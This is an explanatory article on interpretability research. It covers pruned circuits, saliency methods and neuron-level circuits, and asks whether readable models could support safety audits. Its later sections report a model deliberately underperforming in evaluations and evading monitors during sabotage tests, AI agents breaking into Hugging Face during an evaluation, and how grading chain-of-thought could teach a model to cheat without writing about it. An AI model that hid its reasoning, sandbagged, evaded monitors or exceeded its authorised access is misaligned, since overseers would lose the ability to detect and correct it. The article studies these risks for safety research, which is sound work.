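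The extraction method addressed some of Drori's concerns. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", it searched for nodes that reproduced the model's decisions, including its mistakes. It set removed nodes to their average values and prevented LayerNorm from using a smaller divisor than in the full model. Zhang compared circuits only after trimming them to agree equally well with their models, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller.

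At 70% sparsity, circuits in the pruned models contained about three times fewer weights than circuits in the original model, and at 90% about nine times fewer. But removing weights evenly from the whole model would have reduced the number of weights in the circuits by about as much, 3.3 and 10 times. The circuits in the pruned models also contained slightly more nodes, between 15.6% and 15.9% of the 74,160, compared with 15.0% in the original model.

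Without the limit on LayerNorm, circuits from the original model and the 70% sparse models agreed with the full models much less than they did with it, while circuits from the 90% sparse models agreed almost as well. The sparsest models could therefore have seemed to have simpler circuits because of how LayerNorm responded to ablation. This is a reason to repeat the OpenAI comparison with the same limit, although models trained to be sparse may respond differently.

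Other measures didn't improve consistently either. Zhang scored how well individual neurons distinguished one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 after further training alone and 0.791 after removing 70% of the weights and training further. Removing weights seemed to help a little compared with further training alone, but it had the opposite effect in a second vision transformer.

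Zhang tested attribution maps, which rank pixels by importance, by deleting the top-ranked pixels first and recording how quickly the model lost confidence. A faster loss normally suggests a better map. Confidence fell sooner in the pruned models, but it also did so when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. The experiments with TaSc and SaLoss lacked this random-order control.

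One of Zhang's tests supports the circuits themselves. Zhang removed 70% of the original model's weights without further training, then restored only those inside one class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to that class's predictions, measured in log-probability and totalled over the classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. For alligators, removing the weights cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring those in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Pruning can therefore find parts that a decision depends on, at least with these precautions. But a circuit with 15% of the nodes still has about 11,000, far too many for a person to read.

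The study doesn't contradict the OpenAI results, because a model whose weights are removed after training has little opportunity to reorganise its computation. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights from the start could organise its computation around that constraint, but hasn't tested this in vision transformers.

### What changed since the dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights also came from an optimiser, which searched for different weights that gave the same output. In both cases, matching the model's output doesn't establish how the model reached it. Olah (2025) makes the same point in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with sorting algorithms, which can put the same list in order by different steps. Olah was writing about sparse replacements for parts of a model, but the comparison also applies to pruned circuits.

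In weight-sparse models, though, the optimiser produces the explanation, whereas in 2019 it produced rivals to the disputed explanation, the attention weights the model had actually used. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention by objecting that a trained model might never produce such rivals. A similar objection now counts against a circuit that works only in an artificially ablated model.

Drori's evidence is also more direct than Jain and Wallace's. Their alternative weights gave nearly the same outputs as the originals on the same inputs, so they mainly showed that the original heat map wasn't the only possible one. Drori compared a circuit with the model it was supposed to explain and found different attention, different roles for the same nodes and, on same-gender prompts, different answers. The objection that another equally good model might use another mechanism doesn't apply here,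 because the comparison involves only one model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter had already used models with equal attention weights to show that some tasks don't need learned attention. The pronoun circuit with uniform attention shows the same for its own task, but the full model may still use the attention pattern it learned.

Searching for small circuits with a low task loss often made the circuits less faithful, which fits the prediction that improving one measure need not improve others. These results are only weak evidence about whether sparse training moves computation elsewhere, because the computation a circuit misses may always have been outside it. To test whether sparse training does this, researchers would need to compare the computation outside faithful circuits in sparse and dense models.

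## Is special training needed if ordinary models can be read afterwards?

The pruning that produced Drori's unfaithful circuits is a post-hoc method. The OpenAI team relied on pruning too, so even a model trained to be interpretable needed a search afterwards to find its circuits. If researchers need such methods anyway, they might do better to apply them to ordinary models and skip the special training. That was already the better choice for ranking words in 2020, because gradients could rank them without retraining. Two papers from 2026 report small circuits in ordinary language models, and a widely discussed essay claims that most neurons in such models have one main job. But a small set of neurons can still have many connections, and the essay's figures come from a preliminary audit. Some common post-hoc tools also give convincing results that don't reflect the model's computation.

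### Why repair attention at all?

A saliency method scores each input word by its importance to one prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose when methods designed for it already existed. They understood the attention debate to be about which words mattered most to a prediction, and thought the person asking was usually a model developer. Developers need faithful explanations and care less about plausible ones, because the model may not reason as people do. Bastings and Filippova saw no argument for using attention to show developers which words mattered most.

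Their main reason was that a saliency method usually covers the whole path from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes only one point on that path, after the LSTM may already have mixed the words together. They also found it ironic that researchers tested attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by them could use them as the explanation. Attention isn't much more convenient either, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

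This argument is especially strong against the retrained LSTMs, which Bastings and Filippova mention as attempts to improve attention. On SST, the diversity LSTM lost all the accuracy that the ordinary LSTM had gained from context, whereas computing a gradient does not reduce a model's accuracy.

The argument depends on the goal. Bastings and Filippova considered it perfectly reasonable to study what attention heads do, and they thought attention might suit other users. They cited an experiment in which attention trained on human judgements helped people finish a task faster. They also acknowledged the objection that the debate mostly concerned text classification, where random attention weights hardly affect performance. In machine translation, equal weights seriously harm performance. But even there, Ding and colleagues found in 2019 that saliency methods were better than attention at matching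 words with their translations.

### Saliency methods have faults of their own

Bastings and Filippova didn't endorse any particular saliency method, and the methods can disagree even in very simple cases. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word, which is different from how much the word contributed. Suppose a model computes the score 5x₁ + x₂ from two words with values x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The gradient is 5 for the first word and 1 for the second, but multiplying each gradient by its input gives contributions of 0.5 and 2, which reverses the ranking.

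Gradients and word deletion both fail to show a word's importance when the model's score has levelled off. Suppose a review contains two negative words, each with a value of 1, and the score is their sum, capped at 1. The gradient is zero for both words, because a small change in either leaves the sum above the cap. Deleting one word has no effect, because the other still brings the score to 1. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, gives each word 0.5. That seems the most sensible answer, but it depends on inputs containing fractions of words, which the model never receives in normal use.

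Bastings and Filippova discuss further problems, including that deleting words produces strange texts. Some saliency methods have also proved unreliable or violate basic requirements. More fundamentally, a list of word scores explains a prediction only in a narrow sense, and Bastings and Filippova doubt that anyone could fully understand a deep network's prediction from the input words alone.

So the case against attention was that saliency methods were better suited to explaining predictions, not that they were reliable. Special training might still help by making them more reliable. Jukić and colleagues found that post-hoc methods agreed with each other more after training had tied DistilBERT's hidden states to their words. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, but the argument about attention doesn't address this use of training.

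### Small circuits among ordinary neurons

A ranking of words can't explain how a transformer closes a quotation, so we also need to ask whether an ordinary model's mechanisms can be read after training. The case for weight-sparse training depends on circuits in ordinary models being too large and tangled to read. Aryaman Arora and three colleagues challenged this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They found circuits of ordinary MLP neurons that were as small and as faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

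Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured faithfulness and completeness with mean ablation, using the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

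Two choices made the circuits small. One was to use the neurons inside the MLP block instead of the coordinates of the block's output, the vector that it adds to the residual stream. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with the output's coordinates, which, like the residual stream's, needn't have any meaning of their own.

The second choice was how to decide which neurons matter. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with a method called RelP. It runs the model on a sentence, then holds some of the resulting quantities fixed, including the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation. This makes the network behave approximately like a linear function around that sentence, so a single backward pass can give every neuron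 a score:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the sentence, v(x′) is its activation on a paired sentence whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse, and m is the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, the neuron's score is 0.3. Circuits of the about 200 highest-scoring neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The final tests used the original model, not the linear approximation.

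These circuits are sparse in neurons but much less so in connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. The quote-closing circuit in the OpenAI model has nine, few enough for a person to follow, which 100,000 is not. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and one counts estimated influences while the other counts nonzero weights. The quote-closing circuit also includes the query and key that determine where the head attends, whereas RelP holds the attention weights fixed and so doesn't explain why a head attends to one word and not another.

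In a case study, Arora and colleagues looked more closely at individual neurons. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then that its capital is Austin. In the chat-trained version of Llama, the automatic method found 257 neurons with high scores for this question. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing "Texas" led the model to name another state's capital.

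Changing the activation of only one "say a capital" neuron could also make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence about that neuron because its description came from a separate project and the intervention tested that description on many questions. The other 234 neurons show how much the diagram leaves out. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

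Their tests also lacked an adversary, so near-perfect scores under mean ablation may be too generous, as the example with four cancelling nodes showed.

### Sparse connections without sparse training

If the remaining advantage of weight-sparse models is that their parts have few connections, one could try to give an ordinary model the same property after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do this by approximating each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

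W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Suppose W has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. If each unit reads from 50 inputs and writes to 50 outputs, a circuit of ten units has 1,000 connections. In a conventional factorisation, where each unit connects to every input and output, a circuit of ten units would have 20,000.

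The procedure records the activations h that the matrix W receives on a small sample of text, then looks for factors A and B, with a fixed number of nonzero entries, that minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖². Errors therefore fall mainly on inputs that the model rarely produces. Another version uses no text and only approximates the weights.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, three Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen3.5-27B. They compared their circuits with those from other methods, including transcoders, on tasks such as choosing a pronoun to match a name. Before pruning, they matched the competing replacements' prediction losses to within 0.001. Their method reached that loss with less than 1% of the data that the trained alternatives needed. Its circuits also generally met the same thresholds for sufficiency and necessity with fewer units and connections. Having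 fewer connections is partly automatic, as it was in the OpenAI comparison, but having fewer units isn't.

They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. Small errors add up from layer to layer, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero values to restore the model's predictions. The alternatives in this test included a weight-sparse model trained from scratch, so it is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison between special training and post-hoc analysis. However, their sparse model left out the limits on activations that the OpenAI team had used.

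A circuit found in the factorised model may not explain how GPT-2 works. Fine-tuning rewarded the factorised model for predicting the next token, so it could reach the same predictions as GPT-2 in a slightly different way. A unit with few connections also isn't necessarily one that a person can understand, and the sufficiency and necessity scores measure only how many units a task needs.

### Are the neurons already readable?

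Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. He argues that a network's neurons are readable building blocks that researchers can study directly, without first separating them into features. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view by co-writing the 2020 work that made one neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image model, the standard example of polysemanticity, because the neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

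He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It also reports that a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

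Under superposition, the meanings that share a neuron can be unrelated. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds others, each related to something it already detects. The meanings look unrelated only if you can't see the steps between them. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

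The figure that attracted the most attention comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and the audit judged these two sides, or poles, separately. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *I Can See Everything*. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata and his colleagues didn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

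Finding a single main job for 90% of poles doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have only one job, because a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side would count as two clean poles. If the two sides were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have a single main job on each side, and many of those would have two different jobs.

Cammarata also says in the essay that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them are, with no change in the model's size or training data. If this holds up, the choice between special training and post-hoc analysis is less stark, because developers may have been making networks more readable by accident while trying to help deep layers learn.

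### What counts as one main job?

Another of Cammarata's audits shows how much the results depend on the standard used. In 2023, a project he led at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The network hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools or a more generous standard. Mowshowitz, who considers the essay important but overhyped, warns against treating the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison, and the two figures describe different models.

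Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The study of SoLU neurons had a similar weakness, since it covered only the strongest activations. Allowing for offshoots also loosens the standard, because almost any two things can be related through enough steps.

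The two explanations make different predictions. If a network combines unrelated things only because they rarely occur together, there should be many equally good ways to do it, and networks trained from different random seeds should combine different things. If the combinations follow real similarities, the same ones should appear across seeds. An audit would also be more convincing if the judges predicted a neuron's responses to new examples, including weak responses, instead of looking for a theme among examples they had already seen.

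Nanda's other objection would hold even if the 90% figure were right. He argues that knowing part of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with one for socks. The 100,000 edges in the agreement circuits suggest how large that problem is. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, lists two more sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

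Cammarata presents the essay as informal and calls it a working hypothesis. It hasn't gone through peer review, and when IBTimes UK covered it, its technical companion paper had not yet come out. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with it about an acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Some of the most enthusiastic public reactions came from OpenAI employees. This is a good reason to wait for someone outside both companies to repeat the audit, though it doesn't make the audit wrong.

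### Convincing explanations of the wrong computation

Methods that work directly on a model's neurons have a clear advantage over learned features because they don't replace the model with an approximation. Arora and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoder features can also split into several narrower ones, or stop responding to cases that a more specific feature has taken over. Korznikov and colleagues built a sparse model whose true components were known, and an autoencoder recovered them poorly.

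Cross-layer transcoders have a subtler problem, which is that their training can favour skipping steps in the model's computation. They replace all the MLP blocks of a model together, and a feature that reads from one layer can write to the output of any later block. Training rewards them for matching the blocks' outputs with as few active features as possible. Suppose a model works out "Texas" from "Dallas" in one layer and "Austin" from "Texas" in a later one. A faithful replacement needs a feature for each step. But a single "Dallas" feature could write "Texas" into the first block's output and "Austin" into the second's. Training favours this shortcut because it matches the outputs just as well with one fewer feature.

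The resulting circuit would show "Austin" coming straight from "Dallas". If a researcher changed "Texas" to "California" inside the real model, its answer should change to "Sacramento", but the circuit would still predict "Austin". Cross-layer transcoders learned unfaithful circuits in a toy model whose mechanism the researchers knew, but the transcoders don't always take such shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues, who first studied the Dallas question with this method in 2025, found a "Texas" step, and Arora and colleagues found a matching group of neurons in a different model.

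Sparse autoencoders can score well on the usual summary measures of interpretability even when trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. This may be because text is full of distinct, rare features, and a random network preserves much of that structure. Some autoencoder features in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but an average score doesn't show how many. Researchers therefore need to compare their results with those from a random network. The same control would be useful for Cammarata's audit. If judges also found one main job for many neurons in an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B, the 90% figure would be weaker evidence about what the model had learned.

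For attention, these results support the fourth prediction, because saliency methods could already rank words without reducing accuracy, as retraining sometimes did. For circuits, the prediction remains open. Post-hoc methods can now find small sets of neurons in ordinary models, but the connections between them are not yet as few or as easy to trace as those in the best weight-sparse circuits. None of these studies compares a weight-sparse model with an ordinary one of equal performance and training compute, using equally strict tests of faithfulness.

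## Could training for interpretability work as a safety measure?

Researchers can learn from a partly readable model that nobody will deploy. Judging whether a deployed system is safe by reading its internals requires more. Developers have to accept the tradeoffs of making the system readable, the readable part has to include whatever could cause harm, and the system has to stay readable as training continues.

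Neither SoLU nor weight sparsity has met all three requirements. Weight sparsity is far too inefficient for a leading model, while SoLU was efficient but probably hid features. The published tests of both used models trained only to predict text or code, so they don't show what effect later training would have. The closest thing to a readable part in current systems is the reasoning they write out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that this reasoning has become harder to monitor. A more promising idea is to use interpretability tools to guide the training of ordinary models, but the evidence comes mainly from the company developing it.

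### What developers would pay for

When Elhage and colleagues introduced SoLU, they noted that making a network interpretable is trivial if performance doesn't matter, because one could replace it with a linear regression. By 2022 the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, so if an interpretable architecture performed worse, a company would have to spend millions more to get an equally good model. They called this a "tough sell" even if interpretability improved dramatically, though they thought a small loss of performance might be worth accepting.

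A company would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to make up for the performance that SoLU lost without the extra LayerNorm. If the cost of training grew in proportion, a $5 million training run would cost $2–5 million more. Weight-sparse training is far more expensive because it takes 100 to 1,000 times the computation. The first prediction suggests that even these figures could be too low for a leading model, because they come from average loss, but customers pay for difficult tasks, where a constraint may do the most damage.

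Developers do accept some delay and extra computation for safety. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers now inspect a model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors.

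So needing much more compute doesn't rule out a safety measure, although 20% more is far less than 100 times as much. The classifiers also work on ordinary models, so under the fourth prediction they are the alternative that special training has to beat. However, they only look for kinds of activity that their developers chose in advance. A readable mechanism might reveal a danger that nobody had thought to look for, which could justify the extra compute. Researchers would have to demonstrate this advantage on a model that matters, and they have not yet done so with weight sparsity.

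Competition can also push companies toward architectures that are harder to interpret. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly and can therefore do more steps of reasoning without writing them down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra itself than about the risk that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on how easy models' reasoning should be to monitor.

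A common standard would weaken the argument about cost, because no company would fall behind by doing what its rivals also had to do. OpenAI has proposed standards of this general kind. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers on 22 November to agree on what improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each capability threshold. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold "should focus on monitorability".

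The same statement suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If capability measured this way were limited, a company at the threshold might have computing power that it couldn't use to make its model more capable. It could use some of that power to make an equally capable model more readable. This is only a possibility, and OpenAI doesn't mention interpretable architectures in the statement, though it asks for standards that accommodate different technical approaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Under this definition, sparse weights wouldn't make a network more monitorable unless they improved the monitoring of its reasoning or actions.

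Research on small models avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers could study a readable model of moderate size, like the one OpenAI's weight-sparsity team hoped to build, without anyone deploying it. It could suggest mechanisms to look for in a larger model. Researchers could then use ablation to check whether the larger model has them, but this can't rule out other mechanisms. The method for making models readable may also not carry over to larger ones, since SoLU seemed to help less in the largest model tested. Elhage and colleagues took this as a reason to test interpretability methods on the largest models.

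### Why a partial reading can mislead an auditor

Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand more neurons, even though it may have hidden some features. That is a sensible standard for research. An auditor who finds a dangerous mechanism in the readable part of a model has also learned something important, however small that part is, but one who finds nothing there still knows little about the rest of the model.

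Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for some dangerous behaviour. The auditor can read 60% of the neurons and would recognise the mechanism if it were among them. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, finding nothing lowers the chance that it exists to about 4%.

However, superposition can store rare features with the least interference, and a mechanism for rare behaviour probably depends on rare features. Training for readable neurons may therefore leave those features in the unreadable part of the model. If only 5% of such mechanisms end up in readable neurons, finding nothing lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 9.5%. An auditor who assumed that the readable neurons were a fair sample would wrongly think the search had more than halved the risk. The first prediction explains why rare features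 are the most likely to lose their place in the readable part, and the second explains why the model may still use them elsewhere.

Circuits can be incomplete in a similar way, because pruning replaces removed activations with their averages. If a neuron activates at 10 on one text in 100,000 and at zero on all others, its average is 0.0001. Replacing its activation with that average changes almost nothing on ordinary texts, so pruning would discard the neuron. The resulting circuit could match the model on every example the auditor tried and still omit the neuron that produces the dangerous behaviour. Drori's pruning also produced circuits unlike the full model, but fixing that would not solve this problem.

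More testing can help only if the tests bring out the behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. An auditor would especially want to read the internals of such a model, but would have few examples of the behaviour to guide the search.

Weight sparsity may have an advantage here. If each node has few connections, an auditor could start from a dangerous output and work backwards through everything that feeds into it, without knowing which input triggers the output. But the OpenAI team doubted that this would work even for its bracket counter, and dangerous behaviour in a capable model would probably be much more complex.

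### Readable reasoning and the pressure of training

A model that is readable when one stage of training ends may not be readable after the next. Companies usually follow training on text with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, automated graders score the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the best available example of how reinforcement learning affects a readable part of a model.

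A chain of thought is easier to use than a circuit. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a task, another language model can read the sentence and flag it. But if a grader also reads the chain of thought during training and lowers the score whenever it finds such a plan, the model could raise its score either by giving up cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training rewards both, and the monitor can't detect the second from the chain of thought. This is a simple case of the third prediction, because the score for clean-looking reasoning improves whether or not the behaviour does. Developers can deliberately train attention weights to mislead readers, and grading the chain of thought could produce a similar result by accident.

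OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the same guideline as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought".

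The rule is easy to break by mistake. Graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated and found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, though it couldn't exclude effects that are difficult to measure. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with the analysis. So some exposure to graders doesn't necessarily ruin a chain of thought, but we can't tell from this case how much exposure would.

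Monitoring has nevertheless become less reliable. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers asked it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. According to Gizmodo, the company's own tests showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Gizmodo also notes that a 2025 paper co-written by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

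These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write out its steps, where a monitor can read them. In other evaluations, Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than Sol did.

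A decline in monitorability still makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 80% of them, giving 80 flags. If Astra receives 40 flags, it may have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching only 40%. The number of flags alone doesn't show which explanation is right, though OpenAI's other evaluations favour the first.

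The safety overview doesn't give a cause for the decline. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes one source of pressure, but a more capable model might still, for unrelated reasons, learn to do more of its reasoning internally or to control its writing better. Under the second prediction, we would expect some computation to move out of the text, but the Astra results don't test this because nobody has compared the internal computation before and after. OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought is a core goal of its research. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading what the models write.

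### What an architecture can hold in place

Developers can enforce an architectural constraint such as weight sparsity at every training step, whereas no rule forces a model's chain of thought to match the computation that produces its answer. The written reasoning may be informative because the model learned to reason in human language and needs the written steps, but further training can weaken the link between the text and the computation. With weight sparsity, even if reinforcement learning strongly rewards a new connection, the training procedure will set its weight back to zero unless it is among the largest in its matrix.

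This preserves the number of connections but not what they compute. Suppose a neuron detects opening brackets after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning could change its few nonzero weights so that it also responds to signs that the model is being tested. The network would be as sparse as before, but the auditor's description of the neuron would be wrong. SoLU has the same limitation, since training can change which features appear in a neuron's strong and weak activations even though the formula stays fixed.

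Auditors would therefore have to repeat at least part of their work after each stage of training. Researchers could test how serious the problem is by describing the neurons and circuits of a sparse model, training it further on tasks with rewards, and checking whether the descriptions still predict its behaviour. They should also check whether new descriptions are as easy to find as the old ones. A model might still be readable after its old descriptions had failed, and safety requires only that auditors can read it before deployment.

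Rewarding the model for its interpretability score during this extra training would create the same danger as grading its chain of thought. A weight-sparse model doesn't need such a reward, because the limit on its connections is part of the optimiser. This is the strongest reason to expect architectural constraints to last longer than readable reasoning, though nobody has demonstrated that they do.

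### Using interpretability to guide training

Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, wants to use interpretability during training without requiring a special architecture. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a programme called intentional design. The programme's tools would show what a model is about to learn from each piece of data, and developers would choose which of those lessons the model keeps.

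The essay's example is a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts would improve its mathematics and also teach it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives each sparse autoencoder feature a score:

aᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢₜ (dᵢ · gₜ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, fᵢₜ is its activation at token t, gₜ is the gradient in the residual stream, and T is the number of tokens. In a text of two tokens, a pirate-speech feature might have activations of 2 and 1, and the products dᵢ · gₜ might be 0.3 and 0.2. The feature's score would be (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2)/2, or 0.4. A large score indicates that the update from this text strongly affects pirate speech.

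Goodfire warns that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails, because the data still rewards talking like a pirate and the model learns another way to represent it. The second prediction would lead us to expect this. The company's guiding principle is to avoid "fighting backprop" (backprop is the algorithm that computes the gradients). It says it has found other ways to modify the gradients that training hasn't got around in its experiments so far, but the essay doesn't explain how they work.

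Goodfire's main reported result in this area concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect hallucinations and provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model to address the usual objection that the model will learn to fool the probe by changing its activations while it goes on hallucinating. Training can't alter the copy's weights, so changing the trained model's own activations doesn't earn a reward unless it also changes the text.

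According to the company, this method worked well at removing hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. To the company's surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. That result is evidence against a strong version of the second prediction, that any readable signal soon stops working once developers use it for training. It also suggests a way to benefit from a readable part without directly rewarding the model for how that part looks.

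But the essay is the developer's own account, and it doesn't say how far hallucinations fell. The trained model could also learn to write false statements that don't activate the frozen probe. The best check would be for people to verify the model's statements against reliable sources, without using the probe. The result also covers only one behaviour, for which researchers can collect many examples. It would be much harder to train a probe on deception that appears once in 100,000 conversations.

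Goodfire addresses a second objection, that developers can't use interpretability as an independent test of a model if they have already used it in training. It suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and reserving slower, more thorough tools for the final test. This works best if the two sets of tools fail for different reasons. If each misses 10% of dangerous mechanisms independently, together they miss 1%, but if they rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may both miss the same 10%. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the test can be. It also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training a leading model.

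Intentional design comes closer to meeting the cost requirement than the other two, because it leaves the architecture alone and Goodfire wants every training tool to justify the computation it uses. It is weakest on coverage, because developers can reject only the lessons that their tools detect and label correctly. Goodfire says its techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviours and small circuits. The meaning of a model's parts can also change during training, so labels that were right at the start may be wrong later. Goodfire lists this among the hardest problems it has to solve.

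On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. He considers the four groups credible, but points out that they will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI has been in talks with Goodfire about a possible deal, so it would be best if another group could check the findings.
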